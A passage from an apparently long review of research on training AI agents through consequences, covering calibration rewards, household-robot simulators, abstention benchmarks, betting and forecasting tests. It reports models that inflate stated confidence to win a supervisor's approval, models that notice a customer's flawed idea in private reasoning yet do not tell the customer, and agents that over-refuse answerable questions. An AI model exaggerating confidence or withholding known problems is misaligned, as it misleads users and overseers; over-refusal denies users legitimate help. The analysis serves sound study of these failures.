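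Ma and colleagues also found that RLCR lowered accuracy, to 56.5 percent on their math tests, compared with up to 60.4 percent for training on correctness. They then separated the two rewards. The correctness reward affects only the words of the reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward affects only the words that state the confidence, so a model can't get a better confidence score by giving a worse answer. They also score confidence partly against the share of attempts at the same question that succeeded, which is less noisy than a single result. Their method reached 60.8 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. When they merged the rewards again and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 57.3 percent and ECE rose to 0.258.

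### Only appearing calibrated

A model can also get a perfect ECE by always stating its average success rate, even though that doesn't show which attempts are likely to succeed. Training on the Brier reward discourages this, because an agent that can tell its good attempts from its bad ones scores better if its stated confidence reflects the difference. ECE alone can't distinguish such an agent from one that always states its average, so Hathidara's comparisons within the first three steps are more informative than the headline fall in ECE.

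A harder problem arises when an agent gains something from being believed, as Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) show in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. Suppose a supervisor approves an action only if the agent's stated confidence reaches a threshold, and the agent is rewarded both for approved actions and for a good Brier score. If the true chance is p and the threshold is t, exaggerating just enough to win approval adds (t − p)² to the agent's expected Brier penalty. The agent benefits from exaggerating whenever the expected reward from approval, suitably weighted, exceeds that amount. Every threshold rule has this problem if some of the agent's best actions fall short of the threshold. In their experiments, which kept the best-scoring of several replies, the predicted inflation appeared in three families of open models.

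In the television shop, combining the Brier score with a reward for what the shopper does next can teach the assistant to exaggerate. Say there is a 60 percent chance that a set has 8K, and a cautious shopper buys only if the assistant is at least 80 percent sure. Claiming 80 percent instead of 60 raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.2² = 0.04. On the purchase score used earlier, where a suitable set earns 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the sale earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. An assistant trained on the sum of the two would therefore claim 80 percent, whereas one trained on the Brier score alone would say 60. If the chance of 8K were 40 percent, the sale would earn −0.2 on average and the assistant would have no reason to exaggerate, so scoring the consequences does limit the harm. But in the 60 percent case, the exaggeration still takes away the shopper's choice to buy only when the chance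 is at least 80 percent.

By a formula in the proof, about 150 cases are enough to detect a 20-point exaggeration with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 5 percent risk of a miss. For a 10-point exaggeration, about 600 are enough.

Lovén and colleagues list two remedies, and one is to have a separate system state the confidence. If that system gains nothing from the sale, it has no reason to exaggerate. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, built a system that could fill this role. It summarizes an agent's run in 48 statistics about the probabilities the agent assigned to its own words, then uses a simple regression to estimate the chance that the run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, ECE was 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence and 0.031 for the calibrator's. AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, however, so the calibrator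 had mostly learned that agents usually fail that exam. The calibrator also does not change the agent's wording, and a reader may pay more attention to an answer that sounds certain than to a low number beside it.

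## Agents in simulated homes and robot tasks

Household robots seem like an ideal case for training on consequences, because a robot can check what its user says against the room. If someone asks it to load a dishwasher that isn't there, the task will fail whatever anyone says. The case for this training depends on two claims. The first is that experience in a simulated home teaches a model physical facts, such as where a cup is after someone carries it to another room. The evidence for this is fairly good. The second is that such experience teaches an agent to refuse or question an instruction that conflicts with its surroundings. To study this, researchers have mostly tested existing models rather than training new ones.

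### Learning where the cup went

Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Meet World Models*, fine-tuned language models on records from VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. Some records came from a search program that looked for sequences of actions that would reach a goal, such as having a fork and a plate on the table. The program earned 2 points for each part of the goal it achieved and lost 0.1 at every step, which discouraged irrelevant actions. Other records came from agents that wandered around and moved things at random while the simulator tracked every object. The researchers turned the records into four kinds of exercise: writing a plan, naming the activity that a plan describes, counting the objects in a place, and listing the rooms an object had passed through.

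The language models then learned the right answers by ordinary supervised training. Only the search program acted for a reward. Nothing the models wrote changed the simulated home, so the environment had consequences only for the search program.

Training on a few narrow exercises can make a model forget other things. To limit this, Xiang and colleagues used elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

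λ × Σᵢ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the original value of one of the model's weights, θᵢ is its new value, and Fᵢ estimates how much that weight matters for predicting ordinary text. The penalty is larger for changing an important weight than for changing an unimportant one by the same amount, and the constant λ sets its overall strength. They combined the penalty with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

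Scores on 18 test tasks rose by an average of 64.28 percent in relative terms, but the gains varied widely. For the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the score for tracking objects rose from 33.9 to 98.7 out of 100, and counting accuracy rose from 30.4 to 67.0 percent. Accuracy at naming activities rose only from 88.0 to 88.5 percent. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 3.44 to 3.54, compared with 3.68 for LoRA without the penalty. The models clearly learned to keep track of objects, but no comparison model received the same amount of training on written text about housework, so the experiment doesn't show that they needed a simulator to learn this.

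*Grounding Large Language Models in Embodied Environment with Imperfect World Models* (Liu and Zhao, 2024) examines whether the simulator has to be accurate. Liu and Zhao used their method, GLIMO, to train models on simplified versions of a puzzle game and a driving simulator, then tested them in fuller versions of both. The fine-tuned Llama-3 models completed more tasks than GPT-4. Replacing some of the training data with data from the fuller versions helped, but the benefit shrank quickly once that data made up a quarter of the total.

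In GLIMO, an existing language model explores the simplified simulator and writes up its experience as questions and answers for training. In the puzzle game, the trained model completed 78 percent of tasks when GPT-4 had written the data and 51 percent when Llama-3-8B had. Some of what the trained models learned may therefore have come from GPT-4 rather than from the simulator.

Later work makes more use of failure. *Growing Through Experience* (2025) turns successful and failed episodes into preference data, counting an episode as successful if the agent reached its goal. *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) stores lessons from experience in a repository that the agent can consult, which reduced physically invalid actions in two household simulators. Trial and error can also add to what a model learns by imitation. *When the World Is the Test Suite*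 (2026) reports that a model based on Qwen3.5-4B succeeded on 55.4 percent of simulated robot tasks after supervised fine-tuning and 73.8 percent after reinforcement learning. It also covers another study in which reinforcement learning raised task completion only from 15 to 18 percent.

Xiang and colleagues, and Liu and Zhao, scored plans, answers, completed tasks and perplexity, but not calibration or sycophancy. The later results also cover only completed tasks and invalid actions. A model that tracks a cup's location perfectly might still agree with a user who misremembers where it is.

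### Instructions that don't fit the room

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models do when an instruction doesn't match the room. The model gets an instruction and a written list of the objects in the room, and must state the goals for a robot to achieve, such as "soap inside washing machine". The researchers altered tasks from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, in four ways. They mentioned an object that wasn't in the room, removed an object the task needed, replaced the names of objects with synonyms, or swapped the whole room for one with nothing the task needed.

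These are some of the results for VirtualHome. Each figure is the share of absent objects that still appeared in the model's output.

| Model | Extra object mentioned | Needed object removed | Unrelated room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.5% | 36.6% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.0% | 46.7% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.5% | 31.1% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2% | 45.5% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 8.3% | 20.1% |

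The larger models mostly ignored an extra object, so they could evidently use the list. They made up objects mainly when the task required them. In BEHAVIOR, whose instructions are more concrete, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash never mentioned a missing object in the unrelated room. All these models are now old, and current ones may do better.

Feedback helped only when it was specific. After general advice to correct its answer, Llama-3-8B still mentioned 59.1 percent of the absent objects in the unrelated room. When the feedback named the objects the model had made up, the figure fell to 25.4 percent.

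A plan can be wrong even if it mentions only objects that are present. One model was asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, and it turned on the shower. Another model noted that there was no cat to pick up and set the goal of picking up some clothes instead.

Trial and error in a working simulator might not cure this, even though an attempt to open a missing dishwasher would produce an error. If the task is impossible, then making up a dishwasher, turning on the shower and politely refusing all fail, so a reward for completing the task is 0 in each case. Under the group-based training that Zhu used for database agents, equal rewards produce no learning. A small penalty per step, like the 0.1 in VirtualHome's search program, would encourage the agent to give up early, but not to tell the user why. To teach refusal, designers would have to include impossible tasks and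 reward the agent for identifying them.

### Eight reasons for a robot not to act

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested models on a wider range of bad instructions, using 1,250 photographs from five robotics datasets. They assumed a robot with a camera and a gripper but no other senses or tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the objects in each picture, fixed rules worked out which instructions would be inappropriate, and templates put these into words. The 6,069 instructions fall into eight categories:

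| Category | Example | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | "Give me the rubber duck" (there is none) | 1,250 |
| Ambiguous object | "Move the wooden block" (there are several) | 420 |
| Underspecified request | "Move that over there" | 1,246 |
| Personal preference | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 |
| Physical impossibility | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 50 |
| Missing ability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 1,067 |
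| Contradiction | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 837 |
| False premise | "Turn off the monitor" (it is already off) | 957 |

In each case, the robot should acknowledge the problem or ask for clarification instead of acting. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so most often, but on only 39.0 percent of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model for planning robot actions, did so on 16.5 percent. The average across six models was 41.3 percent for missing objects and 2.6 percent for ambiguous ones.

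Yeke and colleagues also sorted GPT 5.4's failures by type. In 964 cases it simply picked one of several possible targets, in 702 it treated an object as visible without good evidence, and in 430 it made up a target. When it lacked a sense, it sometimes planned a substitute test, such as squeezing an object to learn something its gripper couldn't feel. The model held back less often when it was allowed to reason more, perhaps because it found more workarounds.

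Some of these failures seem reasonable. In 287 cases, GPT 5.4 planned to search for the object and then act, which seems sensible if the object, such as a rubber duck, might be just outside the photograph. Someone who asks for "the wooden block" when there are several may be happy with any of them. The low rates therefore partly reflect a strict standard for when to stop.

Explicitly allowing the robot to abstain and giving it examples raised the abstention rate from 18.2 to 93.6 percent for Gemini Robotics and from 15.4 to 88.6 percent for GPT 5.4 Mini. The models could apparently recognize many of the problems but didn't treat stopping as an option. However, every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100 percent.

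### Judging the question without looking

Scoring answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones reveals that kind of over-refusal. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, paired 1,636 unanswerable questions about simulated and scanned interiors with 1,636 answerable ones. They first had 50 people watch videos of homes and write questions for a robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4 percent lacked the context needed for an answer.

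People recognized 91.2 percent of the unanswerable questions, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognized 42.8 percent. The model did well when the information wasn't in the video, as with "Who put the vase on the table?", but recognized only 4.4 percent of questions that could refer to more than one object.

Telling models when to abstain helped much less than the results from *The Yes-Man Syndrome* suggest. With general instructions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognized 75.9 percent of unanswerable questions, up from 28.6 percent, but it also refused many answerable ones, so its overall accuracy at deciding whether to answer went from 60.0 to 59.1 percent. A navigation agent with more detailed instructions refused almost every question, including 99.5 percent of the unanswerable ones, and its accuracy was 49.7 percent.

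Fine-tuning on labeled examples seemed to work far better. Wu, Zhou and colleagues then checked whether the trained model was using what it saw:

| Version | Unanswerable questions recognized | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.9% | 59.6% |
| Fine-tuned with the right images | 83.3% | 86.5% |
| Fine-tuned, random images | 83.3% | 85.9% |
| Fine-tuned on text alone | 86.1% | 86.5% |
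| Simple classifier using only the question's words | 85.1% | 85.9% |

The images made practically no difference. Certain words, such as "who" and "design", were much more common in one kind of question than in the other, and the models had learned to rely on them. When the same question appeared with two different scenes, the models gave the same reply, even if only one of the scenes contained the answer. On a standard test, such a model would look appropriately cautious even though its caution didn't depend on what was in the room.

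These models learned from labels, but training on consequences could teach the same shortcut. Suppose an agent in a simulator gets a reward of 1 for each right decision about whether to answer, and the question's wording alone predicts 86 percent of those decisions. The agent can then average 0.86 without looking at the scene, and looking can add at most 0.14. Designers can remove the shortcut by using each question in some scenes where it has an answer and others where it doesn't. This is easy in a simulator, where a program can remove the teddy bear from a scene and still ask "What material is the teddy bear on the bed?"

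### Advice that the agent could check

An agent that can act can check what a user says before deciding whether to believe it. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this when a user offers bad advice. The tasks involve software, tool use, customer service and exam questions rather than homes. For most of them, a language model that could see the correct solution wrote a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as "I think you need to update" a certain configuration file. The researchers added this suggestion to the instructions and changed nothing else, and the agent was free to ignore it.

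The table shows how much the suggestion lowered scores, in relative terms, on three of the six benchmarks. On the first two, agents could run commands and test their work. Humanity's Last Exam consists of single questions that the model had to answer without such checks.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 10.9% | 11.2% |
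| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4% | 9.2% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.0% | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.1% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 24.2% | 20.5% | 15.9% |

Being able to test advice didn't reliably protect the agents. All five lost more on Terminal-Bench, where they could try things out, than on the exam, though the tasks and suggestions differ too much for a clean comparison. Agents most often followed bad suggestions because they accepted them as fact without examining them.

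Checking did help agents that used it. Wu, Li and colleagues ordered agents to always follow the bad suggestion on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The agents still solved 50 to 61 percent of the tasks, because running the tests exposed the mistake.

The customer-service tasks show a different failure, closer to flattery. On average, agents noticed the problem with the customer's idea in their private reasoning in 92 percent of runs. When the three Gemini models noticed it, they failed to tell the customer 23 to 34 percent of the time. A general warning about misleading suggestions made this failure less frequent. The warning also cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss on Terminal-Bench to 18.3 percent, but left its loss on SWE-bench Verified at about 11 percent. Since these are finished commercial models, the results don't show which part of their training made them so compliant.

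In *Knowing When to Yield*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) used ALFWorld, the text-based household chores in which Hathidara trained agents to state their confidence. A simulated user tells the agent where to find an object, and the statement comes in a true and a false version with the same wording. The agent can accept the statement, reject it, inspect the place or ask the user. A hand-written rule chooses the option with the lowest expected cost.

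Let π be the chance that the user is right, and let a wrong decision carry a penalty of 1. Accepting the user's claim then has an expected penalty of 1 − π, and rejecting it has an expected penalty of π. In one example, the user says that a saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The agent has no idea whether this is true, so π is 0.5 and either choice has an expected penalty of 0.5. Asking carries a penalty of 0.25 and inspecting 0.10, so the agent opens the cabinet, finds a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim. When each inspection gave complete information, this rule of choosing the lowest expected penalty made no mistakes on 972 statements, and a simpler policy of always inspecting did equally well.

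The rule also shows why simulated users need to be right about as often as real ones. If they were right 95 percent of the time, the average penalty for accepting their claims would be 0.05, less than the 0.10 penalty for inspecting, so training on consequences would teach the agent to believe them without checking.

A more serious problem is that bad advice often did little damage to the task. Every strategy Cheng and colleagues tried, including always believing the user, completed every chore, because an agent that found the wrong cabinet empty kept searching. Even when they counted the extra steps, they could not detect a difference between their rule and blind trust on unfamiliar games with a user who answered questions perfectly. A reward for finishing chores quickly would therefore give an agent almost no reason to doubt the user. Blind trust is clearly worse only if believing a false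 statement is penalized separately, as it is in the researchers' other comparisons.

### Training agents to ask

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether consequences teach an agent to question its instructions. The researchers trained a small vision-language model to control a robot in Habitat, a simulator of home interiors. A user might ask for "the cup" when the home contains several. The robot has to find them, ask yes-or-no questions such as "Is it the red cup?", and bring the right one. A language model with access to the right answer plays the user.

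They compared three rewards. The third rewarded task success, progress and useful questions, and subtracted points for delay and for asking too many questions. To judge which questions were useful, they gave the language model Llama-3 a full written description of the home and had it work out the best sequences of questions in advance.

| Reward | Success in unfamiliar homes | Success with new kinds of ambiguity |
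|---|---|---|
| Bringing the right object | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Each step toward bringing it | 34.9% | 16.5% |
| Success, steps and useful questions | 89.8% | 65.2% |

When rewarded only for bringing the right object, the robot never succeeded and never asked a question. Presumably it never happened to search, ask and fetch in sequence, so it never received a reward to learn from. A larger model that sometimes asked questions from the start might learn from outcomes alone, but in this experiment asking needed its own reward, as stated confidence did in the calibration experiments.

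The trained robot asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary in unfamiliar homes. Every task was ambiguous, so the study doesn't show whether the robot would ask pointless questions about a clear request. The user always knew the right answer, so the robot never had to contradict anyone.

A second group learned by imitating about 40,000 successful demonstrations and reached 48.2 percent in unfamiliar homes. This is evidence that acting for a reward can beat imitation, although the group that acted also got direct feedback on its questions. The demonstrations came from the same simulator, so the result doesn't compare training in a simulator with training on text.

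Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask-to-Clarify*, found that fine-tuning a model on vision and movement completely erased its ability to hold a conversation, which would also leave it unable to object. Their system uses one component to clarify instructions through dialogue and another to control the robot, and it outperformed existing methods on 11 real-world tasks.

None of these studies compared models trained in a simulator to abstain or ask questions with matched models trained to do so from text alone. The closest to the text-trained group is the text-only model that Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained. It did as well as their model that saw images, but only because the wording of the questions revealed the answers. A fair test would give both groups the same questions, worded so that they didn't reveal which ones had answers, and measure how often each group wrongly went along with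 the user and how often it wrongly refused.

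## Betting, forecasting and games in which losses carry forward

Betting is a simple setting for studying what carrying losses forward adds to a reward for being right, because a bettor who misjudges a horse has less money for every later bet. A simulated robot that brings the wrong cup, by contrast, loses the reward for one episode and starts the next in a freshly reset home.

### The Kelly rule

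Suppose a bet pays even money and wins 60 percent of the time. Someone with £100 who wants the highest average profit from this one bet should stake all of it, because that earns 0.6 × £100 − 0.4 × £100 = £20 on average, and any smaller stake earns less. But if they keep staking everything, they will soon lose a bet and have nothing left.

The Kelly rule, which J. L. Kelly derived in 1956, gives the stake that makes a bankroll grow fastest over many bets. If p is the chance of winning and r is the profit on each pound staked when the bet wins, the best fraction of the bankroll to stake is

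(r × p − (1 − p)) / r

The numerator is the bettor's edge, the average profit per pound staked, so a bettor without an edge should stake nothing. At even money r is 1, so a bettor with a 60 percent chance of winning should stake 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or 20 percent of their money.

A second bettor wrongly believes that the chance of winning is 80 percent, and so stakes 60 percent of the bankroll each time. This is what happens to £100 if exactly 60 percent of the bets win:

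| Believed chance | Stake | After 10 bets | After 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | £122 | £749 |
| 80% | 60% | £43 | £0.02 |

Both bettors backed the same winners. On a single £100 bankroll, the overconfident one has the higher average profit, £12 against £4. Rewarding profit therefore encourages oversized stakes if the bankroll resets after every bet, but penalises them if it carries forward.

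A reward can have this effect without persistence, however. In *KellyBench* (2026), Grady, Parker and colleagues reward agents for the change in the logarithm of their bankroll after each round of bets. These changes add up to the logarithm of the final bankroll divided by the starting one, so the rounds can be scored separately. They also show how growth depends on accuracy. If the odds are fair and the bettor spreads the whole bankroll over the possible outcomes in proportion to their believed probabilities, then

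average log growth = (market's distance from the truth) − (bettor's distance from the truth)

Distance here means KL divergence, which preference training also uses to measure drift. In the example, even money implies a market estimate of 50 percent, which is 0.020 from the truth. The overconfident bettor is 0.105 away, so the bankroll's logarithm falls by 0.085 per bet. This change equals the bettor's logarithmic score minus the market's. In theory, then, training with a bankroll that carries forward should affect a model's confidence in the same way as scoring each forecast separately.

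Carrying losses forward might still help by giving the agent a record of its mistakes. An agent that has lost money for two months has reason to think it is overconfident. But the bankroll depends on what the agent stakes, not on what it says, so losses will make its statements more cautious only if training ties those statements to the stakes or if caution in betting generalizes to them.

### A season of football bets

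Grady and colleagues had agents bet their way through the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League, which had 120 matchdays. On each one, the agent saw the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds, wrote and ran its own prediction programs, and placed bets on results or the number of goals. It then received the results and new player statistics. A season took 500 to 1,000 tool calls. Each of five models played it five times:

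| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100.0% |

Only three of the 25 runs made money, and six lost everything. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3 percent made it hard to profit. But agents had to place only one bet per matchday, of as little as a penny, so any agent could have nearly broken even by betting the minimum. The large losses are therefore good evidence of overconfidence. On the bets they placed, all five models' probabilities were also less accurate than the market's.

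The agents rarely learned from losing. In seven runs, the agent never retrained its prediction program after the season started. In one case, Opus noticed that its apparent edge on a match involving Burnley, a newly promoted team, was implausible, but it followed its program anyway. By contrast, a GPT-5.4 agent concluded from its results that it couldn't beat the market and switched to penny bets. Losses averaged 11.1 percent in runs where the agent adapted fully and 70.0 percent in runs where it didn't adapt at all, but the stronger models did most of the adapting, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

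The agents' statements about risk also did not reliably match their actions. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule in its reasoning, yet in seven runs the agent wrote code for the rule and never used it when betting. One of these agents, a Kimi model, later accidentally staked 98 percent of its remaining money on a single match.

### How choosing bargains creates overconfidence

*JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 324 Japanese horse races over ten race days. The agents estimated each horse's chance of winning without seeing the odds or choosing a stake. The researchers afterward calculated what a version of the Kelly rule would have earned by betting on each agent's top pick. The rule bet only when the estimated chance times the payout was more than 1, and never staked more than 1 percent of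 the bankroll.

Twenty-five of the 29 models forecast better than someone who gave every horse in a race the same chance. All 29 still lost money on average, with losses ranging from 3.2 percent of the bankroll for GPT-6 Astra to 67.5 percent for a small Qwen model. One reason is that the Japan Racing Association keeps about 20 percent of the money bet.

Another reason is that the rule tended to select horses whose chances the models had overestimated. In a closer comparison of nine models, all nine overestimated how often their selected bets would win. When GLM-5.3-Flash forecast races directly, it gave its selected horses an average chance of 16.78 percent, but only 5.21 percent of them won. Yet seven of the nine models underestimated their top picks' chances overall when forecasting this way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, gave its top picks an average chance of 17.94 percent, and 22.05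 percent of them won. For the top picks that the rule selected, its average estimate was 17.47 percent, but only 7.16 percent won.

For example, suppose many horses each have a 10 percent chance of winning, and a winning £1 bet returns £8. A forecaster estimates their chances at 5, 10 or 15 percent equally often, so the estimates are right on average. A bet looks profitable only if the estimate is above 1/8, or 12.5 percent, so the forecaster bets only on the horses rated at 15 percent. The forecaster expects to make 20 pence per pound on them (0.15 × 8 = 1.2) but loses 20 pence on average (0.10 × 8 = 0.8). If every estimate were two percentage points lower, the forecaster would be too pessimistic on average, but would still bet on the horses now rated at 13 percent and overestimate their chances.

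Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. It is worse when the market knows things the forecaster doesn't, because a large disagreement with the market is then usually the forecaster's mistake. Stake sizes explained little of the losses. When Xie and colleagues recalculated GLM-5.3-Flash's bets with equal stakes, it still lost about 55 percent of the money staked, compared with 56 percent with the original stakes.

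The same thing could happen to an assistant that recommends products. If it estimates the value of fifty televisions and recommends the one that looks like the best bargain, it will tend to recommend one it has overrated. Its average calibration across all fifty estimates could be excellent even though the claims shoppers act on are too optimistic. Training on the consequences of purchases would score only the recommended television, which gives it an advantage here over scoring every statement equally.

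Showing agents the odds also helped. In a separate test, five models moved their forecasts close to the market's when they saw the odds, and three of the five no longer found any bets that looked profitable. Without the odds, the models had found more than 2,000 such bets per run, which lost 40 to 48 percent. The agents were justified in deferring to the market here because the odds contained information they lacked.

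Xie and colleagues also tested whether agents learn from results. They compared agents that could revise their forecasting program after each race day with copies that kept the first version. Revision significantly improved the forecasts of seven models and worsened those of three. The improvements came mainly from correcting overconfidence. In one run, Kimi-K3's first program gave its top picks an average chance of 53.9 percent. After a bad first day, the agent revised the program, which then gave the same horses an average of 29.3 percent, and its forecasts improved greatly. The two best models never revised their programs.

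This is the best evidence in these studies that an agent can use a record of its mistakes to become less overconfident. However, the record consisted of forecasting scores rather than lost money. It was also too short for finer corrections, since each race day produced only 24 to 36 results. Qwen3.5-9B kept rewriting its program in response to these results, averaging 13 versions per run, and ended up with much worse forecasts than its frozen copy.

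### Betting with fictional money

Agents can also reveal their confidence through how much of a fictional currency they bet. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) asked three models to predict whether six other models would answer each of 100 math and logic questions correctly. In one condition, they gave only a yes-or-no prediction. In the other, they started with a million "LLMCoin" and bet between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds. Winnings and losses carried over through four rounds.

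Betting did not significantly improve accuracy, which was 81.5 percent with bets and 79.1 percent without (p = 0.089). But the size of a bet did indicate confidence, since 168 of the 170 bets of at least 40,000 coins were right, compared with about 74 percent of the bets of up to 1,000 coins. Timing may explain some of this difference, because models had more coins to bet in later rounds, when they were also more accurate. The control group reported no confidence levels, so the pilot can't show whether a bet is more informative than a stated percentage.

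Accuracy also rose by 12.0 points between the first and last rounds with stakes, compared with 2.9 points without them (p = 0.011). The models with stakes started 4.1 points lower, which accounts for part of the larger gain, but they finished 4.9 points higher. Todasco suggests that a falling balance may be more noticeable than being told that a prediction was wrong. With nine runs per condition, this is only weak evidence that carrying losses forward helps a model learn within one session.

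All three betting studies tested already trained models, and none trained a model on its wins and losses. They therefore show how models behave when losses carry forward, but not whether training on such losses could make them better calibrated or more honest.

### Training on events that have resolved

Models without special training in forecasting tend to be overconfident about real events. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. When the models gave a number above 90 percent, they were wrong 15 to 32 percent of the time. Nel also reports expected calibration errors of 0.120 to 0.395, but the highest, for GPT-5.2, is probably too high. The prompt asked for the chance that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 apparently gave its confidence in its own answer instead. Only one of its numbers was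 below 50 percent, although its other scores imply that it answered "no" to roughly 230 questions.

Training a model on forecasts scored against actual outcomes can reduce this overconfidence. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter model questions from another prediction market, Polymarket, along with news headlines from before the forecast date, and rewarded each forecast by its Brier score. After training on more than 100,000 questions, most of them machine-generated, a version that combined seven forecasts per question reached a Brier score of 0.190 on new questions, compared with 0.215 for the model before this training. ECE fell from 0.089 to 0.062. The market did better on both measures, at 0.151 and 0.043.

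The learning algorithm mattered as much as the reward. GRPO, which Zhu used for database agents, normally divides each attempt's advantage by the group's standard deviation. When Turtel and colleagues trained with this division, 39.3 percent of the forecasts were below 10 or above 90 percent, and many were exactly 0 or 100. Without it, 7.9 percent were below 10 or above 90.

Suppose the true chance of an event is 90 percent, and two attempts state 90 and 100 percent. If the event happens, the second attempt's Brier reward is higher by 0.01. If it doesn't, the second attempt's reward is lower by 0.19. On average, stating 100 percent earns 0.01 less (0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01), so the reward favors stating 90 percent. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation turns them into +1 and −1 in both cases. The attempt that stated 100 percent then gets +1 nine times out of ten, and training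 pushes the model toward certainty. A good scoring rule can therefore still produce overconfidence if the algorithm discards the size of the differences in reward.

In the same study, the model made $52 on stakes of $433 in simulated trading. The trades were separate one-share bets made after training, so no loss reduced a later stake or affected what the model learned.

A follow-up study got a bigger improvement with a larger model and far fewer training questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that a program had generated from the news, with a logarithmic score as the reward. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and its ECE from 0.218 to 0.104. Combining seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered the Brier score only to 0.239,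 so averaging can't explain the gain. The improvement carried over to questions written by people, but each episode was a single forecast and nothing persisted from one to the next.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the agent gather its own evidence in up to ten steps before forecasting. Training lowered ECE from 0.185 to 0.128. But the trained agent's Brier score was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent, although the questions were hard and the market's own score was 0.189. Training also raised the share of questions the agent answered from 79 to nearly 100 percent, because the reward was 0.55 for no forecast and 0.75 for a forecast of 50 percent. The two ECE figures aren't fully comparable, since the untrained agent's covers only the questions it answered.

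Other work comes closer to training agents on the consequences of their own forecasts. *FutureWorld* (2026) has agents research unresolved questions and rewards them once the outcomes are known. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays how events unfolded, so that an agent can update its forecast as news arrives. Giving its agents a persistent memory reduced the cost of research more reliably than it improved forecasts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that one model trained on tens of thousands of news-based questions has not yet been tested with real money or against expert forecasters.

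Calibration improved in all three training experiments. None of them measured honesty toward a user, and, as in the earlier experiments on stated confidence, there was no user to please.

### Training on games

In games, losses carry forward within an episode because a bad move leaves a player in a worse position for the rest of the game. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by having them play against themselves in tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a simple form of poker with three cards. The reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

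The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks of math and general reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 34.0 to 43.4 percent after training on poker alone and to 44.5 percent after training on all three games. Some habits seemed to carry over from the games to math. Late in training, the model calculated expected values in 78 percent of the games that the researchers examined and in 28 percent of its math solutions. In poker, for example, it would work out that a player with the lowest card loses one chip by folding and two by calling a bet.

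The gains were much smaller for models with more prior training, at 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a model trained to reason. Part of the larger gain probably came from teaching a base model to work through problems at all, which other training could also do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *GameSmith*. They expanded the three games into 29 families and raised the same base model's average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 64.9 percent. Imitating a larger model's play accounted for 17.0 points of the gain, and playing for results added only 2.4.

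Neither study measured calibration or honesty. The Web of Lies benchmark in *GameSmith* is a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth, not a test of the model's honesty. *Stratagem* (2026), another method for training on games, also reports results for math, general knowledge and code. Better reasoning might help a model notice that it is wrong, but it could equally help the model argue for a wrong answer, and some games reward deceiving the opponent.

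### Why delayed losses are hard to learn from

When the result comes only at the end, training has to use that one result to judge everything the agent said. *SPIRAL* penalized all of the losing player's turns equally, including the good ones. If a salesperson makes nine true statements and one false one, and the customer later returns the product, this method discourages all ten equally.

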